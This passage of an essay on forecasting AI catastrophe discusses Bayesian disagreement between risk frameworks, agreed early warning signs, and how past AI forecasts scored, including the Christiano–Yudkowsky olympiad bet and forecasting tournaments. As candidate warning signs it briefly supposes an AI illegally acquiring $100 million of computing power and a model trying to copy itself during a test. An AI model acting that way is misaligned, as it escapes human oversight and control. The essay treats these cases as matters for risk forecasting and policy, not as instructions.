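Averaging over many models doesn't solve the problem, because changing the language changes the weight of a whole group of models. If one group gives catastrophe a 90% chance and the other gives it 5%, the first forecaster's average is 90% and the second's is 5%. This disagreement is limited because a program can translate each language into the other, but the forecasters can be further apart when the shortest such program is longer.

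New evidence can even push them in opposite directions. Suppose an AI company releases a model that finds a large number of unknown security flaws. In one framework this shows that AI's abilities are outrunning human control, so the risk goes up. In the other it is a warning that will wake up governments in time, so the risk goes down. The essay models the gap between the two as a random walk that widens with some events and narrows with others. If each event moves a 20-bit gap by one bit and 40% of events widen it, the gap takes about 100 events to close on average. If 49% widen it, it takes about 1,000, and if more than half do, the two sides may never agree. (The essay says that the wait grows "superexponentially" as the share approaches one half. For equal steps like these, it grows only in inverse proportion to the remaining margin.)

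The definition of the event can also be a serious obstacle to grading a forecast. Some writers define an existential catastrophe as the *permanent* loss of humanity's potential. No finite stretch of history can confirm that the loss is permanent, because a collapsed civilisation might still recover later. Any rule that a judge or a computer could apply will therefore misclassify some futures, and a more elaborate rule requires extra choices that themselves depend on the framework. The problem is much smaller for human extinction, which has a clear definition, although nobody would be left to apply it.

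### Is the evidence really silent?

One critic of the essay imagined aliens on a planet that no meteor has ever hit, who see an object the size of the Moon heading straight for them. They have no past cases, but they can still use physics to predict what will happen. The critic added that arguments about AI risk rely on claims about algorithms, economics and politics, and that there is plenty of evidence about all three. In the critic's view, a perfect reasoner should be able to settle the matter with the information available now.

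The reply was that the aliens agree about how meteors work, whereas people disagree about how AI might cause a catastrophe. More data helps only if the rival theories give it different probabilities, and proponents of two theories can each adopt the successful parts of the other until both theories make the same predictions about the present.

That last step would work against any successful theory, because someone can always add a catastrophe at the end. "The laws of physics hold until next Tuesday" fits all past observations as well as physics does, but nobody concludes that the probability of sunrise next Wednesday depends on one's framework. People reject the addition because they agree it is arbitrary. The essay identifies a real problem, since people disagree about which additions are arbitrary in the case of AI. This is a disagreement about priors, and evidence can reduce it whenever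 the theories have consequences for today's systems. The theory that training scatters AIs across the space of all possible goals has such consequences, and experiments on language models already count against it.

The essay also claims that a thousand years of safe AI would not change the priors. This is true only of theories that place the danger after some event that hasn't happened yet. A theory that gives catastrophe a 1% chance each year would lose 14.5 bits over a thousand safe years to a rival that predicted safety, a likelihood ratio of about 23,000 to 1 in the rival's favour.

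The two frameworks imply different readings of the security flaws because one predicts that governments will respond effectively and the other doesn't. This case may be testable too, since people can see within a few years whether governments did. If the frameworks gave an effective response different probabilities, the result is evidence for one over the other.

### Agreeing on early signs

The essay's remedy is for rival camps to agree on an observable event that would have to precede the catastrophe. One suggestion is an AI system acquiring $100 million of computing power illegally and without human direction. Public health experts already use sustained transmission of a new disease between people as such a sign for pandemics. The camps must also agree in advance which way the event would move their estimates, so that neither can reinterpret it later.

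Cosmos Institute gives a similar reason why early data were useful during the COVID pandemic. Researchers could use figures for hospital admissions and case severity in models that predicted deaths, and compare the predictions with actual deaths. No comparable model connects a laboratory finding about deceptive AI with a probability of extinction. An agreed early sign would provide part of that connection.

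The sign must also be more likely under one theory than under the other. If it has a 10% chance under both, seeing it doesn't help us tell which theory is right. Suppose instead that the sign has a 60% chance of appearing within five years under a theory of high risk, and a 10% chance under a theory of low risk. Two forecasters accept these numbers, but one starts 90% confident in the high-risk theory and the other 10%.

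| What they observe | First forecaster's confidence in the high-risk theory | Second forecaster's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 90% | 10% |
| The sign doesn't appear | 80% | 5% |
| The sign appears | 98% | 40% |
| Three independent signs of equal strength appear | 99.9% | 96% |

After one sign, their estimates are still far apart, because their starting odds differed by a factor of 81 and both multiply their odds by the same amount. After three signs, they nearly agree. Agreeing to update this way is less risky for the sceptic than it may seem, since each sign that fails to appear lowers both estimates.

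Choosing which signs to count involves a trade-off. If an AI had already stolen $100 million of computing power, that would be strong evidence of danger, but there might be little time left to act. Milder signs, such as a model trying to copy itself in a test, appear earlier but are easier to explain away. The camps could agree on a series of signs and assign probabilities to them before each test. The pessimist could then earn credit before a catastrophe, but would lose credit if the signs didn't appear.

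## How have wide and narrow AI forecasts fared?

Christiano and Yudkowsky did agree on one sign in advance. In November 2021 they discussed whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, between 2022 and 2025. Christiano published both probabilities in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* early in 2022. His was 8% and Yudkowsky's was at least 16%, which Christiano later counted as exactly 16%.

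AI reached gold level at the International Math Olympiad in July 2025, the last olympiad that counted for the forecast. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that its model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours each, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. A prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

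### What the olympiad result is worth

Here is how the two men did on the logarithmic score, beside someone who said 50%:

| Probability of gold | Score, given that AI won gold (bits) | Score if it hadn't (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 8% | −3.64 | −0.12 |
| Yudkowsky, 16% | −2.64 | −0.25 |
| Anyone who said 50% | −1 | −1 |

Yudkowsky scored 1 bit better than Christiano, as much credit as Christiano had promised him in advance for a gold medal. If there had been no gold medal, Christiano would have won by about an eighth of a bit. But someone who knew nothing about mathematics or AI and said 50% would have beaten Yudkowsky by 1.6 bits and Christiano by 2.6.

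This is weaker support for saying 50% than it looks. Suppose a forecaster hears ten equally bold claims and one comes true. Saying 50% every time scores −10 bits in total, while saying 10% every time scores −4.7. An ignorance prior can also give answers other than 50%. Equal weight on five outcomes (a first gold in 2022, 2023, 2024, 2025 or later) gives an 80% chance of a gold by the end of 2025, which would have scored better than 50%.

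Some people who followed the subject also gave higher probabilities than either man. One reader of Christiano's post estimated 30%. Another thought the prediction market's 58% was far too high and bet it down to 40%. A third believed that most people working in deep learning would estimate more than 16%, and Christiano admitted this made him uneasy about the bet.

If someone had trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally, a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1 would raise their weight on Yudkowsky from 50% to 67%. Christiano first suggested an update of this size, then moved it to a footnote after a reader called it far too strong. Each man had thought about the olympiad for a few hours at most, so the result is only indirect evidence about their theories of AI.

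The question also had little bearing on their main disagreement, which is about fields that attract heavy investment. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. He and Yudkowsky looked for better questions, including some on which Yudkowsky could make a very surprising prediction, but found none that would resolve in time.

Even with better questions, it would take many of them to distinguish between forecasts that differ by a factor of two. Suppose that Yudkowsky said 16% and Christiano said 8% on each of a long series of independent questions, and that 16% was exactly right. Yudkowsky would gain an average of 0.05 bits per question, so he would need about 130 questions to build up a lead of 100 to 1.

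In the same post, Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the four olympiads. The gold-level systems of 2025 solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, so he was right to think that solving the hardest problem was much less likely than winning gold. Yudkowsky gave no probability for it, so this forecast can't show that Christiano predicted better than he did.

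### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute asked many more people about the olympiad in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the source of the extinction estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor criticised. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that have resolved so far. Four of them were about AI's performance on tests. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text.

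| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The experts did better on all four questions, by a total of 6 bits, or a ratio of about 65 to 1. That ratio exaggerates the evidence, because all four results reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. If together they count as only one question of average strength, the ratio is less than 3 to 1.

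Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields had nearly identical accuracy. Both groups overestimated the progress of green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did, which made them less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate.

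Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas. One predicted no change, which is Patel's default written as a number, and the other extended the current trend. Both did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. This is evidence for continuity as a default across a broad mix of questions, but it doesn't help identify the exceptions. On the AI tests, a forecast of no change would have failed badly.

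The median of the participants' answers was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change formula, but it didn't clearly beat the trend.

### Would wider forecasts have scored better?

In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt set up a contest that tests the width of forecasts more directly, because forecasters had to give a full distribution of possible scores. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best AI performance on four benchmarks as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

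The best score on MATH was then 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022, and Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they predicted 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. Progress was also somewhat faster than they expected on a benchmark for recognising actions in video, but somewhat slower on one for resisting deliberately misleading images.

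Bad luck made the forecasters' miss on MATH look worse. Google's result came out on the day the question resolved, and if it had come out a day later, the forecasters would have been much closer. But the result surprised others too. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 for a separate forecast of MATH performance in 2026, and the 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

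The table shows scores for made-up forecasts of the MATH benchmark result in June 2022. The bell curves peak at the crowd's forecast of 12.7% and stop at zero. Each score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the percentage point where the result fell.

| Forecast | Score for the actual result, 50.3% (bits) | Score if the result had been 12.7% (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, standard deviation of 5 points | −44.4 | −3.6 |
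| Bell curve, standard deviation of 10 points | −14.7 | −4.5 |
| Equal probability for every point from 0 to 100 | −6.6 | −6.6 |
| 90% on the narrow bell curve, 10% on the flat forecast | −10.0 | −3.8 |

A flat forecast scores better than both bell curves on the actual result. The bottom row is more useful because it shows that the 10% hedge improves the narrow forecaster's score by 34 bits here, and would have worsened it by only about 0.1 bits if the result had been 12.7%.

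Hypermind's software limited how wide some of the forecasts could be, but this explains only part of the error. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% range. For MATH, he was about 90% sure that the result of 50.3% would have been above his 95th percentile even if he could have chosen any shape for his distribution.

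The next year's results show that a forecast needs more than width to score well. By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt had entered his own forecasts this time, and the results fell at their 41st and 66th percentiles. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he ranks the Metaculus crowd slightly ahead of himself and the Hypermind forecasters last, since the MMLU result was again far outside their distribution. On MATH, however, Hypermind's forecast scored better than his despite being narrower, because it was centered close to the result.

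Steinhardt also found this in the 2022 tournament, where the experts' ranges for 2024 MATH and MMLU scores were narrower than the superforecasters' but looked better in 2023 because they were centred on higher scores. The final results confirmed this, as the experts had given both outcomes more than twice as much probability as the superforecasters had.

AI forecasts have not always been too cautious. According to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023), a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Anyone who responded by shifting every forecast later would have done so just before the largest surprises.

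### Forecasts that have resolved since 2025

Forecasters who pay close attention to AI have recently come much closer on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people, mostly early in their careers, half of whom expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right about a set of machine-learning research tasks. They overestimated progress on fixing software bugs (88% predicted, 80.9% achieved) and underestimated it on cybersecurity challenges (62% predicted, 82% achieved).

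The forecasters did worse on AI's effects in the world. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. All three ratings went up. The median answers score −3.1 bits in total, slightly worse than the −3 bits from answering 50% on each.

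People who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected them later. This can happen, as Epoch AI points out, because two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about how much those scores mean.

Broader panels have continued to underestimate progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert in late 2025 predicted that the best score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed. However, a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. The median forecast for 2026 was therefore about three problems too low, and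 the score predicted for the end of 2030 was reached about five years early.

By May 2026, seven months early, AI could complete software tasks nearly as long as the same panel had forecast for that year. The panel's distributions therefore look too narrow, although a median alone can't prove it. A quarter of the superforecasters had predicted at least 60% on the programming problems by 2030, so some individuals expected much faster progress than the median suggests.

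A forecast can depend more on the wording of the question than on the state of AI. In 2025 the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carried a $1 million prize. The median for both experts and superforecasters was about 20% by 2030. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Reynolds interviewed the superforecaster Dan Mayland, who gave 40% by 2030 but only 2% by 2027. His 2027 figure was low because of the small print, since the institute that awards the prizes waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a solution.

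In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. Willison reproduces a mathematician's account of the dispute over credit, which was about a rival team's work and not about whether AI had produced the solution. Under the question's rules, "by 2027" will still count as a no. Mayland will score well because his forecast was about the prize rules, and anyone who gave 50% because they expected AI to be good enough by then will score almost one bit worse than him.

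So far, the forecasters who have done badly have mostly been those who expected too little progress. *AI 2027*, one of the most specific forecasts, predicted a great deal. It is a month-by-month scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI takes over AI research. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update uplift and revenue* (2026), a repeat check by the same team, found that reality was moving about 70–90% as fast as the scenario. Bio Anchors, which had a far wider distribution, predicted that effective computing power would grow only about half as fast as it has, measured in orders of magnitude a year. The comparison favours *AI 2027*, which came out five years later, when there was much more evidence to extrapolate from. But it shows that a detailed theory can be wrong on every exact date and still be a better guide than a wide forecast centred on the wrong rate.

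### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

Yudkowsky defends narrow forecasts in principle. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he argues that people shouldn't criticise a forecaster merely for concentrating probability more than they do, because learning about the world means concentrating probability. If two people concentrate it on different outcomes, they should look for a test to decide between their views. He also thinks most of the future can't be predicted, and a great futurist picks out the few narrow aspects that can. In his view, these rarely include the date of an event until it is about two years away.

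On this view, it would be unfair to grade him on questions he never claimed he could answer. But somebody has to record beforehand which claims he is singling out as predictable. Otherwise his supporters can decide afterward that only the claims he got right were meant to be predictable.

The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky shows how hard it is to judge such forecasts afterwards. Hanson expected AI to grow out of a broad economy in which many firms gradually accumulate and share knowledge. Yudkowsky thought that a single project with a good enough design could pull far ahead of everyone else. People who think Hanson won point to the enormous amounts of computing power and human writing behind today's models, and to the several companies that have stayed close to one another. But after AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go in 2017 without studying human games, Yudkowsky argued that reality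 was even further from Hanson's position than his own had been.

Yudkowsky's and Hanson's views each fit part of what happened. One general method now produces systems that translate, program and prove theorems, which fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on design. But these systems learned from a vast store of human knowledge, and training them costs more than most organisations can afford, as Hanson's emphasis on accumulated content and investment would suggest. In their debate, the two gave very few dated probabilities that anyone could score, and their central question, whether AI will have a fast takeoff, is still open.

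Remarks from the 2021 discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky are a little easier to check. Yudkowsky said that GPT-3 had very few applications because it was "not quite right and not quite complete". He compared it to a car that can handle 99% of road situations, which is worth almost nothing. Christiano thought the bigger problem was that GPT-3 was still "really dumb", which implies that smarter versions would sell. Revenues since then favour Christiano's diagnosis, because newer models still make mistakes and people pay for them anyway. They don't refute Yudkowsky's larger claim that AI will have only a modest effect on the world economy before it passes a critical threshold, because the $30.4 billion in annualised revenue at the end of 2025 was well under 0.1% of world output.

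Also in 2021, Yudkowsky suspected that scaled-up GPT models would stall at around the level of GPT-4. When GPT-4 came out in 2023, he said that it was smarter than he had expected the technology to get. Later models have gone far beyond it. Someone could defend his suspicion by arguing that the newer models rely on additional training in step-by-step reasoning, so they aren't simply larger versions of GPT. But Scott Alexander judged this change too small to count as a new method. On balance, Yudkowsky seems to have underestimated progress. Because he didn't give a probability, we can't say how many bits he should lose for this error.

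In 2022 the researcher Ben Garfinkel used several such episodes to argue against deferring to Yudkowsky. He argued that Yudkowsky had made a dramatic and apparently overconfident prediction about technology at each stage of his career. In his late teens and early twenties, for example, Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was likely to kill everyone within a decade. Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky had probably thought about AI risk for longer than anybody else and had developed many of the original arguments. But he thought Yudkowsky's record of predictions at least offset this, so his estimates of the risk deserved no more weight than those of other established researchers.

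One critic replied that anyone who enters a new field will have a mixed record. People who make no large claims avoid large errors, so counting errors rewards those who stay quiet. The critic also thought that we should defer to people mainly about which ideas to take seriously, and much less about exact probabilities. By that standard Yudkowsky did extremely well, since many researchers who once dismissed AI risk have moved towards his view. Others objected that Garfinkel had held a youthful mistake against Yudkowsky.

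Garfinkel conceded that he had used the examples that came to mind, which he had labelled as cherry-picked, and that a thorough search might have turned up more successes. He said he might drop one of the examples, and that he should have done more to defend his conclusion about how much weight Yudkowsky's views deserve. But he stood by the nanotechnology example, arguing that few people that age start an organisation to prevent a disaster they think is imminent, and that the prediction closely resembles the one Yudkowsky makes about AI today.

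The two sides are partly answering different questions. Originality is a good reason to read someone's arguments, but a government deciding how much to spend or a student choosing a career also needs to know whether the chance of disaster is nearer 5% or 99%. Garfinkel is right that calibration matters for those decisions, but his list isn't enough to measure Yudkowsky's. He would need all of Yudkowsky's predictions, including the dull ones, with a probability for each.

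### From test scores to catastrophe

After the first year of his forecasting contest, Steinhardt believed that AI researchers were worse than professional forecasters at predicting progress, largely because of what colleagues had told him in conversation. A year later, when he could compare written forecasts, the AI experts did better than the superforecasters. He suspects that people try harder when they have to write down a number, and that the experts who volunteer to do so may be better than average.

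In the 2022 tournament, a good record on benchmarks didn't help identify whom to trust about disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of the risk of various catastrophes by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants weren't consistently more or less worried than the rest. With 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI, the comparison could have missed a modest connection. Another group of questions resolves in 2030.

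Christiano had said in advance that a gold at the olympiad would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a very fast takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. Both changes correspond to likelihood ratios of roughly 2 to 1. They are about when powerful AI arrives and how suddenly, and linking either of those to the deaths of billions of people requires a further argument.

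The Forecasting Research Institute has also tried to find questions that would make that connection. It brought together 22 people in two groups, one that gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and one that gave 0.12%, and asked them to look for events before 2030 that would most change their minds. The groups' initial odds differed by a factor of about 200, so a sceptic would need eight independent pieces of evidence, each favouring the concerned group by 2 to 1, to get from 0.12% to just over 20%. The olympiad result need not be one of them, because a sceptic who expects AI to become very capable and remain under control had just as much reason to predict a gold medal.
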